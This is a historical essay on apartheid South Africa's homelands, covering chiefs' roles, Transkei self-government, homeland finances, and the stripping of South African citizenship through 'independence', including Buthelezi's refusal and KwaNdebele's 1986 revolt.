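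### Chiefs who refused and chiefs who bargained

Albert Luthuli, a chief in Natal, lost his post in 1952 because he would not resign from the ANC. He became its president, and in 1962 he wrote that the 1951 Act turned chiefs into "minor puppets and agents of the Big Dictator". *Custom, citizenship and rights* (de Souza and Jara 2010), a booklet of submissions to Parliament on repealing the Act, quotes this passage and a 1959 article in which Nelson Mandela wrote that no chief could keep his post unless he submitted to Verwoerd. Luthuli's dismissal fits Mandela's description.

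The government could also banish opponents to another part of the country. An amendment to the 1927 Act made the Governor-General Supreme Chief throughout the Union and allowed him to order removals "without prior notice to any person concerned" (South African Government, 1956). A whole community could suffer for resisting. The Makuleke in the northern Transvaal opposed homeland policy, and the government moved them onto land under Chief Mhinga, who had co-operated in their removal. Their own chief became a headman under Mhinga.

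Most chiefs probably fell somewhere between Luthuli and Mhinga. The historian Shula Marks called this the "politics of the tightrope", and Evans gives examples of chiefs who defended their followers against betterment for as long as they could. In what became Lebowa, some backed women who cut the fences of government farms and ploughed the land. A chief could also delay a survey or ask for something in return for his consent, which gave him some bargaining power because the government was often in a hurry.

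Officials hoped to build a Zulu homeland around the king, Cyprian Bhekuzulu, but found that many Zulu speakers in the area did not accept his authority. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, a Zulu chief, presented himself as a hereditary prime minister. He drew his legitimacy from the monarchy while keeping the king away from power, and he became the government's preferred candidate.

Some communities avoided rule by chiefs. Africans had bought farms in the Transvaal and Natal under exceptions to the 1913 Act, but the government later put their land inside a homeland and under a chief. Some of these chiefs then charged other people a fee for plots on it. According to de Souza and Jara's booklet, hundreds of such communities objected, some of them in court, and many obtained elected "community authorities", which the 1951 Act also permitted. Because they had title deeds, they could argue that the land had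 never been a chief's to allocate, which most people in the reserves could not.

### Lennox Sebe's chieftaincy and ethnic support

In the Ciskei the government had to revive chieftaincy, which the British had largely broken there a century earlier. Lennox Sebe, a former teacher and school inspector who led the homeland from 1973, had not inherited a chieftaincy but obtained one, along with a tribal authority. Chiefs sat in the homeland's assembly by right, so the title would give him a seat even if he lost an election.

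The historian Jeff Peires called the Ciskei's nationalism "pseudo-ethnicity". Sebe had come to power by appealing to Rharhabe Xhosa who resented the Mfengu, many of whom had better jobs. He later needed both groups, so he began to promote a single Ciskeian nation with its own monument on a mountain. This nation was hard to distinguish from the Xhosa across the Kei river in the Transkei, who spoke the same language and had much the same history.

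People may accept a chief whose office was invented if he settles disputes fairly or gets them a school. In eastern Nigeria the British appointed "warrant chiefs" with no customary claim to rule. Some of them won acceptance within a generation, but others were so unpopular that women rose against them in 1929. Sebe's origins are therefore weaker evidence against him than his failure to persuade many people that the Ciskei was a nation.

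Ethnic politics had more support elsewhere, including among the Swazi and Ndebele groups that had campaigned for homelands. Shireen Ally's article on Swazi nationalism takes its title from someone who asked whether a hungry person would not follow a man who promised him maize. Such support may have had more to do with land and jobs than with a wish to live under a chief.

Some educated Africans also wanted stronger chiefs. Shortly before he died in 1951, Pixley Seme, a founder of the ANC, urged Verwoerd's department to adopt tribal authorities, and officials welcomed his endorsement. He thought restored chiefs would defend African interests, but under the Act they answered to the department.

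### Whether "puppet" is the right word

Radicals were attacking chiefs as agents of white rule well before Mamdani wrote. South African History Online's *Chief obstacles in the way*, a mid-twentieth-century text, lists three obstacles to African progress: chiefs, "dummy institutions" such as the Bunga, and the ANC. The category of chiefs includes both Luthuli and Botha Sigcau, which suggests that it was too broad to explain much. In the 1970s Marxists such as Wolpe and Legassick described the homelands as puppet regimes that kept labour cheap, and others called those who worked for the homelands a "collaborationist" middle class.

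From the 1980s onwards, social historians objected that this left out what Africans had done. A theory in which chiefs simply obeyed cannot explain why some of them fought betterment and others took part in it, or why officials spent so long trying to win the Bunga's support. Evans similarly argues that Africans influenced the policy even though they had almost no part in making the laws, and that they used ethnic identity to get land, money and influence.

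Mamdani could accept most of this. His argument is about the institution, which let the government dismiss a chief whether or not he served it willingly. He could add that the government had decided which kinds of initiative would be rewarded. Swazi campaigners asked for an ethnic territory and eventually got KaNgwane, while the Natives Representative Council asked for an end to the pass laws and got nothing. People who saw this had a good reason to organise as Swazis or Ndebeles, even if they would have preferred to organise as workers or as South Africans. Mamdani argued that indirect rule divided resistance in this way.

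This reply seems right about the limits of what chiefs could win, but it is less useful for explaining what happened within those limits, where a chief's choices could matter a great deal to the people under him. It also explains little about timing. KwaZulu became self-governing fourteen years after the Transkei, partly because officials could not settle what to do about the Zulu king.

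## Self-government without control of law or money

"Self-government" can refer to four powers that do not always go together: choosing leaders, making law, raising revenue, and having a say in outside decisions that affect people at home. An ordinary town council makes few laws and often depends on grants, but its residents vote for the national parliament that sets those limits. People in the homelands had no such vote, so similar limits mattered far more to them.

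Mandela (1959), in *Verwoerd's Grim Plot*, set two conditions for self-government. The people must freely elect their government, and that government must be able to make laws without interference from any other authority. He thought the plan then before Parliament met neither condition. It provided for no elections, and one official publication praised tribal councillors for working "without fear or prejudice, because they are not elected". He was wrong to expect no elections, since the Transkei held one four years later.

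### Verwoerd's case for the 1959 Act

The Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act of 1959 assigned Africans to eight national units by language and culture, wherever they lived. A commissioner-general represented the South African government in each unit and gave it "guidance and advice". The Governor-General could, whenever he thought fit, give law-making powers to a unit's territorial authority, the top layer of the chiefs' councils created in 1951. In an explanatory White Paper, the government promised to replace white administrators and agricultural officers with Africans as they qualified.

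Butler, Rotberg and Adams (1978) point out in *The Black Homelands of South Africa* that the Act did not define self-government or set a timetable for it, and that the government could still rule the reserves by decree.

Verwoerd had defended the principle behind the Act for years. In his Senate speech *The Policy of Apartheid* (1948), he said complete separation would have been ideal for both Africans and Europeans if history had given each a country of their own. Since it had not, he proposed that whites remain masters of most of South Africa, but said that in the reserves "we are prepared to allow the Natives to be the masters".

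He argued, as African nationalists did, that every nation should govern itself, but he denied that Africans in South Africa were one nation. The Tomlinson Commission had likewise held in the 1950s that whites were a nation that would never give up its separate existence, and that Africans formed several nations with their own languages and cultures. On these premises, South Africa had no African majority. Whites were one people among many, and in 1959 they could claim to outnumber any single African "nation".

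In February 1960 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told South Africa's Parliament that a "wind of change" was blowing through Africa. In *Hendrik Verwoerd's response to the 'Winds of Change' speech*, Verwoerd (1960) replied that justice was also due to "the white man of Africa". Some people abroad took Verwoerd's plan seriously. Evans notes that Dag Hammarskjöld, the secretary-general of the United Nations, encouraged him to develop it further.

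The government defined a nation inconsistently. It counted English and Afrikaans speakers as one nation, but it gave the Xhosa two homelands and put the Pedi and the North Ndebele, who spoke different languages, in the same one. By the 1970s both the Xhosa and the Zulu outnumbered whites, so the numerical part of the argument no longer held even by the government's own definition.

Mandela objected mainly that nobody had asked Africans to agree. He wrote that even a fair division of the country would be unjust unless all its peoples accepted it, and proposed a national convention elected by everyone. W. W. M. Eiselen, Verwoerd's chief official, had argued that only a small minority of Africans wanted a single society. An election for the convention would have tested this claim, but the government never held one.

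There was also some doubt about what Verwoerd was offering. Eiselen had written in March 1959 that self-government would "stop short of actual surrender of sovereignty". In April 1961, after Britain had voted against apartheid at the United Nations for the first time, Verwoerd said that he would consider independence "in the light of the pressure being exerted on South Africa". In a debate recorded in Hansard the following January, D. E. Mitchell, an opposition member, said he hoped Verwoerd's own supporters now realised he meant it. Vorster was more candid about the purpose in 1966, when he told a private meeting of the National Party that its cardinal principle was to preserve Afrikaner identity within a white sovereign state, and that separate development was only a means to this.

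### Choosing leaders: the Transkei in 1963

Matanzima asked for a locally controlled African state in 1960. In April 1961 a member of the Transkei's territorial authority proposed self-government, which apparently surprised officials. According to South African History Online's *Transkei Constitution Act No 48 commences*, Matanzima chaired the committee that worked on the constitution. Evans says the government imposed self-government hurriedly and with little consultation, whereas Butler and colleagues say the drafting was slow. Officials held most of the seats on the committee, so the process may not have been open even if it was slow. The constitution took effect on 30 May 1963, despite widespread opposition in the Transkei.

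The Transkei's assembly had 109 members. Four paramount chiefs and 60 other chiefs sat by right, and voters elected the other 45. All 64 chiefs owed their posts to the South African government. The franchise was generous by South African standards, since every adult citizen of the Transkei could vote without the property and education tests that the Cape had once applied to Africans.

A November 1963 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, put the electorate at 880,000 and the number of candidates at 180. Matanzima's rival was Victor Poto, paramount chief of western Pondoland since 1918. South African History Online's *Victor Poto* describes him as a reforming chief who had sat on the Natives Representative Council and who supported multiracialism and opposed apartheid. He wanted white people and white investment in the Transkei, while Matanzima wanted an all-black state,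 which fitted Verwoerd's plan much better. Time reported that an overwhelming majority of voters favoured Poto.

But the assembly, not the voters, chose the chief minister, and a candidate needed 55 votes if every member took part. Poto would have needed ten chiefs even with the support of all 45 elected members, while 55 chiefs could have elected Matanzima on their own. On 6 December 1963 the assembly chose Matanzima, who owed his victory mainly to the chiefs.

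The ballot was secret, and The Spectator (1963) observed that the electorate did not know where each member stood. The claim that most elected members backed Poto therefore rests on the positions they took in public before and after the vote. The best evidence is a 1964 newspaper report, republished by the Sunday Times (2014). By then Matanzima's Transkei National Independence Party had about 63 supporters in the assembly, most of them chiefs, and Poto's Democratic Party had about 46, most of them elected. Each party had spent the previous five months trying to win over the other's members, so the December vote may have split differently. At the same session Matanzima's side voted out the assembly's chairman, who supported Poto.

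Mandela's objection was sound in substance, although he had not foreseen an election. The constitution had already given the chiefs a majority, so nobody needed to tamper with the ballot papers. The election did give voters an official opposition. The Spectator commented that the new arrangement had in a sense made the struggle against apartheid legal, at a time when the government had banned the main African organisations elsewhere in the country.

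That opposition had to operate under Proclamation R400, the emergency regulations of 29 November 1960 that allowed detention without trial and punished disrespect to a chief. According to a question in Hansard from January 1961, the government could also authorise chiefs to order people's removal. These powers made criticism particularly risky in the Transkei, where the chiefs were also the governing party's largest group in the assembly. In Pondoland the emergency was still legally in force when Butler and colleagues were writing in the mid-1970s.

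In 1965 officials prepared to impose a tribal authority on the district of Mangosuthu Buthelezi, later KwaZulu's leader, without local approval. He replied that he was relieved to learn they didn't need Zulus' approval, and that they should therefore stop asking for it. Five years later, under heavy official pressure, he agreed to lead a territorial authority, and its 200 members elected him unanimously. He had a large popular following, and KwaZulu's 1978 election resoundingly confirmed his leadership. A homeland could therefore have a leader whom many of its people wanted, but it still had to work within a constitution that South Africa had written.

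### Making law

The Transkei's constitution divided the subjects of law as follows:

- The Transkei assembly could legislate on education, agriculture, welfare, courts, local police, local public works, liquor, direct taxation and other local matters.
- Pretoria kept defence, internal security, immigration, foreign affairs, railways, harbours, national roads, the post, currency and banking, and customs and excise. Only Pretoria could amend the constitution.

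Matanzima's cabinet had six members, including himself. According to South African History Online, their portfolios were finance, justice, the interior, education, agriculture and forestry, and roads and works.

This arrangement differed from a federation in two ways, though it resembled one on paper because the central government in a federation also usually runs the army, the currency and the customs. Every bill the assembly passed, even on a subject such as schools, needed the assent of South Africa's state president. The people under the assembly also had no part in electing the central government, as the people of each province do in a federation. Eiselen had explicitly ruled out a federal system in which the members would eventually be equal.

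The assembly still won at least one dispute of some importance, over the language of teaching. Government policy required African children to learn in their mother tongue, a principle many Afrikaner nationalists regarded as sacred. Matanzima introduced a measure to teach them in English from Standard III, roughly their fifth year at school. The South African government disliked the measure but let it stand. This benefited families, since parents had reason to want English for their children, who would need it for many jobs and for higher education.

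Butler and colleagues treat the language decision as evidence that leaders could turn separate development to Africans' advantage. It shows that the South African government would sometimes accept a decision it disliked, at least when refusal would have embarrassed its showpiece homeland. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened over land or labour, because teaching in English took no land from white farmers and did not allow more families to move to Johannesburg. A veto can also influence laws without being used, because ministers who expect a refusal may not introduce a bill.

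The Bantu Homelands Constitution Act of 1971 allowed the South African government to set up assemblies in the later homelands and widen their powers by proclamation. It no longer had to take a separate constitution through Parliament for each territory, as it had for the Transkei. This sped up self-government, but it also meant that a homeland's powers could depend on a proclamation issued by white ministers without a full parliamentary debate.

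### Raising money

The territories had some revenue of their own before self-government. In the 1930s the Transkei's council, the Bunga, decided how to spend about £200,000 of local taxes. In the 1960s the Tswana territorial authority ran a bus service and profitable liquor stores, and spent its funds on schools, roads and boreholes. Such bodies could do useful work with small sums, but a government that had to provide schools, hospitals and pensions needed far more.

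The Transkei's power to levy direct taxes was limited by how little there was to tax. *The Republic of Transkei* (Venter, 1979) gives an estimate of 327,000 Transkeian migrants who had to find work in South Africa. That is about one for every five Xhosa counted in the territory in 1970, though the estimate and the count are from different dates. Rural Bophuthatswana had 3.5 children under fifteen for every man of working age and rural KwaZulu had 3.3, compared with 0.9 for white men. The homelands therefore had many children who needed schools and clinics, but few local wages to pay for these services.

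Suppose a Transkei man produces gold worth £300 in a year. The mine pays him £100, and he sends home £40, which his family spends on food, clothes and tobacco. The Transkei government can collect a few pounds in direct tax from him or his family. The mine and its profits are in the Transvaal, where South Africa taxes them. South Africa also controls the customs and excise duties on what the family buys. The homeland has to educate his children, but it cannot tax most of the value he creates.

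Pretoria made up the shortfall with transfers. These restricted the homeland governments more than a list of reserved powers could, because the money was voted by a Parliament in which homeland citizens had no seats. An assembly with the legal right to build a hundred schools could build only as many as its grant would cover. The transfers also did not free people from migrant labour. As Evans points out, homeland residents relied on the money that relatives earned in the mines and industries of white South Africa.

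### What Tomlinson asked for and Verwoerd refused

The government knew what a stronger economy in the reserves might cost. The Tomlinson Commission, appointed in 1950, delivered a report of 17 volumes in October 1954. It concluded that the reserves could not support the country's African population without heavy state investment, and it asked for about £104 million over ten years:

| Purpose | £ million |
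|---|---|
| Farming, including £27.4 million to restore damaged soil | 33.9 |
| Manufacturing and services | 30.0 |
| Transport and other basic facilities | 13.0 |
| Towns | 12.0 |
| Health, education and welfare | 11.6 |
| Forestry and mining | 4.0 |

The commission wanted to separate farmers from wage earners. Full-time farmers would own plots large enough to live on, and the families who lost their land would work in new industries inside the reserves. It proposed a development corporation to start African businesses and wanted to let white industrialists invest there too. Even if everything went to plan, it expected the reserves to hold only 15 million Africans by the year 2000, with another 6.5 million still in the "European areas". So the government's own experts did not believe the government could separate the races completely.

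Verwoerd accepted the report "in principle" but rejected most of the measures its plan depended on. He wanted to limit spending to £36.6 million, about a third of the sum requested. He refused to end communal landholding or to allow private white industry into the reserves. Instead, he proposed "border industries", factories that white owners would build just outside the reserves and whose workers could live at home.

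Verwoerd had a reasonable argument for keeping white companies out. If whites owned the factories, they might come to dominate an economy that was supposed to belong to Africans. J. L. Sadie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, answered that foreigners had invested heavily in South Africa without making it any less South African. Verwoerd's alternative, the border factory, did not give Africans ownership either. Whites owned the factory and controlled the land it stood on, and the homelands could not tax its profits. The reserve received only the workers' wages, less what they spent in the nearest white town.

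Mandela thought Verwoerd refused in order to protect the supply of cheap labour to the mines and white farmers, which would be threatened if the reserves could support themselves. The decision suited those employers, but Verwoerd also had voters who disliked paying for African development. Tomlinson's scheme had African critics too, including a conference of African clergy at Bloemfontein in 1956, which rejected it and called for a single society.

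Tomlinson's plan might have been too small even with full funding. It was meant to create about 300,000 jobs, while Butler and colleagues expected more than 150,000 new African workers to look for employment in South Africa every year from the mid-1970s. Tomlinson could not have known that estimate, and not all of these people would have looked for work in the homelands. Still, the full £104 million would probably have reduced the homelands' dependence on outside wages without ending it.

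### What happened outside the border

The homeland governments also had very little influence over the places where many of their people lived and worked. The figures that Butler and colleagues give for around 1970 show how large this problem was:

| Official group | In its own homeland (%) | In another homeland (%) | In white areas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venda | 66.9 | 3.3 | 29.8 |
| Xhosa (two homelands) | 55.0 | 1.2 | 43.9 |
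| Pedi and North Ndebele | 53.0 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| Zulu | 51.1 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| Tswana | 34.9 | 0.6 | 64.5 |
| Shangaan and Tsonga | 31.8 | 21.5 | 46.7 |
| Swazi | 16.4 | 6.0 | 77.5 |
| Southern Sotho | 1.6 | 8.3 | 90.1 |

Even with complete control of its own territory, a Tswana assembly could thus have governed only about a third of the people it was supposed to represent. During the white Parliament's 1963 debate on the Transkei's constitution, an opposition member quoted in Hansard raised the position of the millions of Africans who would remain in the "so-called White Republic".

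The government responded by letting the territorial authorities nominate representatives in the towns. These representatives could pass on complaints but could not change the pass laws, rents or wages. When Matanzima proposed reforms to influx control in 1975, Vorster dismissed them. By then Matanzima had led the most advanced homeland for twelve years and was about to accept independence, so he probably had as much bargaining power as any homeland leader would have.

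Buthelezi made better use of his office to speak to people outside his territory. He said in 1971 that homeland leaders had accepted separate development because it was "the only way in which Blacks in South Africa can express themselves politically". His office let him criticise apartheid while the government was banning or imprisoning others who did so. He won attention at home and abroad, but KwaZulu's assembly could not give a Zulu family the right to live in Johannesburg.

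### Factories, licences and salaries

In 1959 Parliament gave £500,000 to a new Bantu Investment Corporation, which was to promote business in the reserves. Mandela called it "eyewash" and said the money would not pay for a single decent railway line or power station. The grant was less than half of one per cent of the sum Tomlinson had requested, although the corporation later received more. By 1978 each homeland had its own development body.

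These corporations gave the homeland governments benefits to distribute. According to Evans, the new bureaucracies controlled trading licences, building projects and state-supported business opportunities. A shopkeeper who wanted to expand had good reason to stay friendly with ministers. Over time the corporations helped create a small, well-connected business class, whose influence outlasted the homelands.

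Industry came mainly through subsidies to outside firms. By 1959 the government had designated 57 towns on the edges of the reserves for white-owned factories, and Mandela expected it to pay companies to move there. Later it reversed Verwoerd's position and supported factories inside the homelands as well. Evans links this change to *Last Grave at Dimbaza*, a 1974 documentary about hunger and infant deaths in a Ciskei settlement. The film embarrassed the government, which turned Dimbaza into an industrial showcase with textile mills and other light manufacturing.

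The firms took advantage of workers' poor alternatives by paying very low wages. Many people nearby had no work, and labour laws made it hard for them to organise, so anyone who refused the pay was easy to replace. Even so, the subsidised factories offered women in the homelands a rare chance to earn money without moving illegally to a city. Evans finds that some became more independent of male relatives as a result.

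The homeland civil services were another source of income. Africans replaced white officials in posts that had been closed to them, and the governments built new capitals at Bhisho in the Ciskei and Mmabatho in Bophuthatswana. Teachers, clerks and agricultural officers could now build careers near home. Chiefs gained new opportunities to charge their followers levies.

Roger Southall, a sociologist who studied the Transkei, was one of the scholars who saw chiefs, bureaucrats and civil servants as a middle class tied to the South African government by its own interests. He also thought that the Transkei's main economic function, even after 1976, was to supply cheap labour and so subsidise white South Africa. These claims are compatible, because a few thousand people could do well out of the new institutions while most families still depended on a mine contract. Those few also had the most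 influence over what the homeland's government did next.

His account helps explain why Matanzima could keep the support of the chiefs after losing the popular vote. It is less convincing when it treats everyone on the payroll alike. A minister who handed out licences to his friends profited from the system in a way that a nurse at a rural clinic did not, although the same government paid both.

Defenders of the homelands could point to services such as clinics. Evans considers the homelands' funding woefully inadequate but historically significant, because it paid for houses, roads and services on a scale unknown in the old reserves. Some young adults moved from white farms to homeland townships for schooling and a house of their own, which white South Africa was refusing them.

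The need for services far exceeded the supply. Butler and colleagues describe populations without piped water, adequate sanitation or ready access to doctors, and put infant mortality at 128 per 1,000 or higher. A doctor in Bophuthatswana said tuberculosis was so common that an X-ray would find it in a patient who had come about a toenail. Most homelands had only just become self-governing, so these conditions reflect decades of neglect by Pretoria more than failures of the new governments. Those governments would have had to spend a great deal to make a large difference.

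Whether the schools and clinics count in favour of self-government depends on what else South Africa could have done with the money. They were clearly better than no spending at all. But the government was already taxing an economy that Africans had helped to build, and it could have paid for the same classrooms in the Transkei without asking anyone to give up a claim to vote for the South African parliament. Homeland politicians could not choose that option, so taking the grant and hiring more teachers was often sensible. Nor did parents endorse the constitution under which Matanzima had taken office by sending their children to the new schools.

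## Declared independence and the loss of citizenship

People in the homelands had no vote for the South African parliament, but as South African citizens they could at least demand one. Ministers hoped that independence would end that demand. Transkei became independent under South African law on 26 October 1976, Bophuthatswana in December 1977, Venda in September 1979 and Ciskei in December 1981. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the government had at first wanted homelands to pass tests of administrative capacity, political maturity and economic development, but it dropped the tests to speed up independence. Each new state had a president, a parliament and an army. Its citizens, including many who had never lived outside South Africa, became foreigners there.

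### How the 1970 Act assigned people to homelands

The *Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act, 1970* (Government Gazette, 1970) covered every African who was not already a citizen of a self-governing homeland, as the Transkei's people had been since 1963. A person belonged to a homeland if he had been born there, had his home there, spoke one of its languages, was related to its people or shared their "cultural or racial background". A child born in Johannesburg to Johannesburg-born parents therefore had a homeland too. Anyone who thought officials had picked the wrong homeland could object and then appeal to the minister, whose decision was final, but nobody could choose to belong to none.

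Section 2(4) of this Act provided that a homeland citizen was not an alien and would "remain for all purposes a citizen of the Republic". The Act assigned people to homelands, and the later independence laws took South African citizenship from everyone assigned to the homeland concerned. Some accounts, including the TRC's list of apartheid laws and South African History Online's *black homeland citizenship act 1970*, say that the Act itself removed South African citizenship, contrary to its wording.

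Government members presented the bill as a form of recognition. In the debate recorded in Hansard, M. J. van den Berg said that a passport describing its holder as "Bantu" was as uninformative as one that just said "European". He said that Africans abroad would now be able to call themselves Xhosa or Zulu, which he called emancipation.

W. G. Kingwill, an opposition member, replied that Africans would have an economic citizenship tied permanently to the Republic and a political one elsewhere, "a citizenship of convenience". By his figures, the number of Africans in the towns had grown from about 2 million in 1946 to 4.5 million in 1967. He also quoted a speech by George Matanzima, Kaiser's brother, who said the Transkei had no work to offer and he was trying to find jobs for his people in the Republic. Kingwill described the bill accurately, though his party also did not want to give Africans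 an equal vote.

### How independence removed South African citizenship

In *South Africa's "Independent" Homelands*, written while homelands were still being declared independent, the South African lawyer John Dugard (1980) explains that the Status of Transkei Act of 1976 declared the territory a sovereign state and listed the people who "shall cease to be" South African citizens. The list started with existing citizens of the Transkei and their children. It also included any South African who had no other homeland and spoke a language used by the Transkei's Xhosa or Sotho population, and anyone related to such people or culturally associated with them.

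The Act did not mention race, and its literal wording could have covered a white trader who spoke good Xhosa. But Dugard knew of no white, Coloured (mixed-race) or Indian person who had lost citizenship under any of these laws.

He distinguishes nationality, which gives a person a passport and a state's protection abroad, from citizenship in the fuller sense of civil and political rights. Africans had been South African nationals without full political rights. Independence gave them political rights in a homeland and took away their South African nationality. South Africa's appeal court, now the Supreme Court of Appeal, confirmed in 1987 that people on Ciskei's list had become aliens by operation of law on 4 December 1981. They did not have to apply or agree to it.

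People already living in South Africa kept their other existing rights, so a man with Section 10 rights could stay in his town, but his children might not be able to. In a February 1978 debate recorded in Hansard, an opposition member warned that a new bill would deny Section 10 protection to children born after independence to urban citizens of an independent homeland. On the same day the responsible minister, Connie Mulder, told Parliament that if the policy reached its logical conclusion, "there will be not one black man with South African citizenship", and that Parliament would then have no moral obligation to accommodate black people politically.

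Mulder's statement caused so much anger that he tried to soften it. According to a 1978 press report, *S. Africa being ‘redivided’*, he suggested that white people would eventually lose their South African citizenship too, because their part of the country would get a new name.

Mulder's reasoning relied on the fact that most democracies did not let foreign workers vote in national elections. West Germany excluded Turkish workers, and France excluded Algerian workers. If every African in Johannesburg was a foreigner, South Africa could claim that it treated its workers the same way and gave all its own citizens the vote. Dugard expected the government to use this comparison against its critics abroad.

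The comparison with Turkish workers in Germany fails because the two groups became foreign in different ways. A Turkish worker was already a citizen of Turkey when he went to Germany. A Xhosa worker in Johannesburg was a South African citizen until South Africa's parliament, which he could not vote for, made him a citizen of a homeland it had created. If a parliament can decide who its citizens are, it can follow the rule that every citizen has a vote without giving the vote to anyone new, by taking citizenship away from people who have no vote.

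An African who had lost his South African citizenship could not easily get it back. A British immigrant could apply for naturalisation, but the law required applicants to be likely to assimilate readily with the country's "European inhabitants". Dugard points out that an African in this position could never meet the test, even if his family had lived in South Africa for centuries.

Independence thus gave a homeland more formal powers but its people less influence. Before independence, a homeland leader who complained about the pass laws was asking his own country's government to treat its citizens better; afterwards, he was asking a foreign government to change its immigration rules. In the 1976 debate on Transkei, recorded in Hansard, an opposition speaker said similarly that Transkei's people would have political rights only where they could have "no influence upon decisions taken in the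 rest of South Africa".

### How many people lost their citizenship

The usual figure comes from the TRC, which says that "some eight million" Africans had lost their nationality by the time Ciskei became independent, but does not explain how it arrived at the number. *population controls intensified*, an article on citizenship and pass law changes in 1986, gives an estimate of nine million. Peace Accords Matrix's *Citizenship Reform*, drawing on a 1993 news agency report, gives almost seven million.

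The lowest figure refers to people living in the four homelands, so it may leave out those in South African towns and on white farms. An exact count was probably impossible, because the law covered people with a cultural association that no census could measure. Eight million is a reasonable but rough estimate.

In 1986 South Africa's Parliament passed an Act to restore citizenship to some of these people, but it helped relatively few of them. According to *population controls intensified*, officials accepted only people who lived permanently outside the four states, and they defined permanent residence narrowly. A migrant whose family home was in the Transkei did not qualify, however many years he had worked in Johannesburg.

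### Leaders who accepted

Kaiser Matanzima had asked for an African-run state since 1960 and saw independence as the way to get one. It would remove the last white officials above him and let Transkei repeal South Africa's racial laws. He also hoped it would strengthen his claim to more land. The election that preceded independence was not free. Before the vote, his government detained leaders of the opposition Democratic Party, which was campaigning against independence. The new constitution gave 75 of the 150 seats in parliament to chiefs.

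Matanzima soon found that sovereignty gave him little power. In 1978 South Africa transferred East Griqualand, a white farming district that Transkei claimed, to the province of Natal. He broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa, the only country that recognised Transkei. Transkei's workers kept going to the mines and its government still needed South African money, so the protest did South Africa little harm. East Griqualand stayed in Natal, and Matanzima later restored relations.

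Lucas Mangope of Bophuthatswana argued that it was worth running a fragmented country, and putting up with foreign anger about it, so that the Tswana could manage their own affairs. He had more resources than Matanzima because his territory contained large platinum mines. Independence also let Bophuthatswana license casinos, which South Africa banned, and the Sun City resort brought in white South African visitors and their money.

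The constitution of Bophuthatswana included a bill of rights modelled on the European Convention on Human Rights. Its citizens could also renounce their new citizenship on terms that the two governments would agree, a concession that Transkei had not obtained. But this did not prevent the automatic loss of South African nationality, which Dugard regards as a condition of independence for all three homelands that had been declared independent when he wrote.

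In Venda, Patrick Mphephu accepted independence a year after the opposition had won most of the elected seats. He kept power with the support of chiefs and by detaining opponents.

Lennox Sebe had the clearest warning against independence. He appointed a commission under George Quail to advise on independence for Ciskei, and in 1980 the commission called it an "unattractive option" unless Pretoria met strict conditions, including that Ciskeians living elsewhere could choose Ciskeian citizenship, South African citizenship or both. The commission's survey found that most people preferred a single South Africa in which everyone could vote. Sebe went ahead without that choice of citizenship. He held a referendum in December 1980, and the official result was almost unanimously in favour. The result is poor evidence of what people wanted because the police detained opponents, especially as the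 commission's independent survey had recently found the opposite.

The four leaders got offices, armies and more jobs to hand out, though the TRC found that they only appeared to control their own security forces. Pretoria watched those forces closely and was prepared to intervene directly. South Africa could draw boundaries and write constitutions by itself, but it could not claim that a people had chosen independence without the consent of someone entitled to speak for them. That consent was the leaders' best leverage, and they lost it once they agreed to independence.

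### Buthelezi's refusal

Mangosuthu Buthelezi kept this leverage by refusing independence for as long as he led KwaZulu. He argued that Zulus had helped build South Africa's mines, farms and cities, and would give up their share of them by accepting independence. KwaZulu was also too fragmented to be a workable country.

His refusal badly damaged the government's plan, because the Zulu were the largest African group and Mulder's goal of a South Africa without black citizens was impossible unless KwaZulu agreed. The 1978 bill would have let the state president change any homeland's legislative powers by proclamation, and Hansard records an opposition member asking whether the president could use this power to push an unwilling homeland into "virtual independence". Pretoria never formally imposed independence on KwaZulu, presumably because nobody would have accepted forced independence as self-determination.

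Because KwaZulu remained part of South Africa, it could also use the South African courts. In 1982 Pretoria announced that it would give Swaziland two areas: KaNgwane, and Ingwavuma in the north of KwaZulu. Swaziland would have gained land, and South Africa would have got rid of several hundred thousand black citizens. KwaZulu's government sued and won because Pretoria had not consulted it as the law required, and Pretoria dropped the scheme in 1984. Transkei, as a foreign state, had recalled its diplomats in protest over East Griqualand, but achieved nothing.

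Critics thought Buthelezi's position was inconsistent, since he condemned the homeland system while running the most populous homeland, including its schools, police and payroll. Refusing independence did not resolve that complaint. KwaZulu still depended on grants from Pretoria, and its people still needed permission to live in Johannesburg. But they kept their South African citizenship, which Matanzima's people in Transkei lost at independence.

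### KwaNdebele, 1986

KwaNdebele, the smallest candidate for independence, had few jobs, and many of its residents spent several hours a day on buses to and from work around Pretoria. Its chief minister, Simon Skosana, still agreed to independence, and the South African government set the date for December 1986.

To enlarge KwaNdebele, the South African government added the district of Moutse to it on 1 January 1986. Most people in Moutse spoke Northern Sotho and wanted to stay outside an Ndebele state, so the transfer was hard to reconcile with the official principle of one homeland for each people. Skosana's supporters had formed a vigilante group called Mbokotho, which abducted and beat men from Moutse and then used similar methods on opponents inside KwaNdebele.

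In May a crowd of many thousands gathered at the Ndzundza royal residence to demand that the government abandon its plan for independence and disband Mbokotho. Young people, commuters, shopkeepers and civil servants joined the protests, and part of the royal family supported them. Strikes emptied government offices. In July a car bomb killed Piet Ntuli, the minister most closely associated with Mbokotho. On 12 August the assembly, which had backed independence, voted to drop the plan. More than a hundred people had died by then. Skosana's successor tried to revive the plan, but the homeland never became independent.

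Evans shows that Ndebele campaigners had helped to create KwaNdebele, so the revolt does not mean that people there had always rejected an ethnic territory. Many had wanted land, schools and recognition for their chiefs. Independence offered little more of these, and it threatened residents' status in South Africa, where they worked. Because the royal house took part, Pretoria also found it hard to dismiss the protesters as township radicals.

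### Stultz's "half loaf" and Biko's rejection

In *Transkei's Half Loaf* (1979), the American political scientist Newell Stultz made the most careful case for accepting independence. The full loaf was an equal vote in one country, which he thought black South Africans had little prospect of getting soon. He argued that with independence, the half loaf, Transkeians could meanwhile live without legal racial discrimination inside their own borders, see Africans in senior posts, and have a government that might press South Africa for more. Refusing it would leave them without these gains while they waited. Stultz did not defend apartheid or claim that Transkei had got a fair share of South Africa.

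Steve Biko had rejected this kind of argument in his 1972 article *Let's Talk About Bantustans*. He objected to the division of the land, but he was at least as concerned about the effect on black politics. He thought separate assemblies gave people a false sense of progress and taught them to see themselves as Zulus, Xhosas or Tswanas when they needed to act together. He also rejected the idea that a leader could use a homeland platform against the system. He wrote that it was painful to see Buthelezi, who could easily have been his own leader, being used. According to Evans, he thought the policy deserved "no moral support from any quarter".

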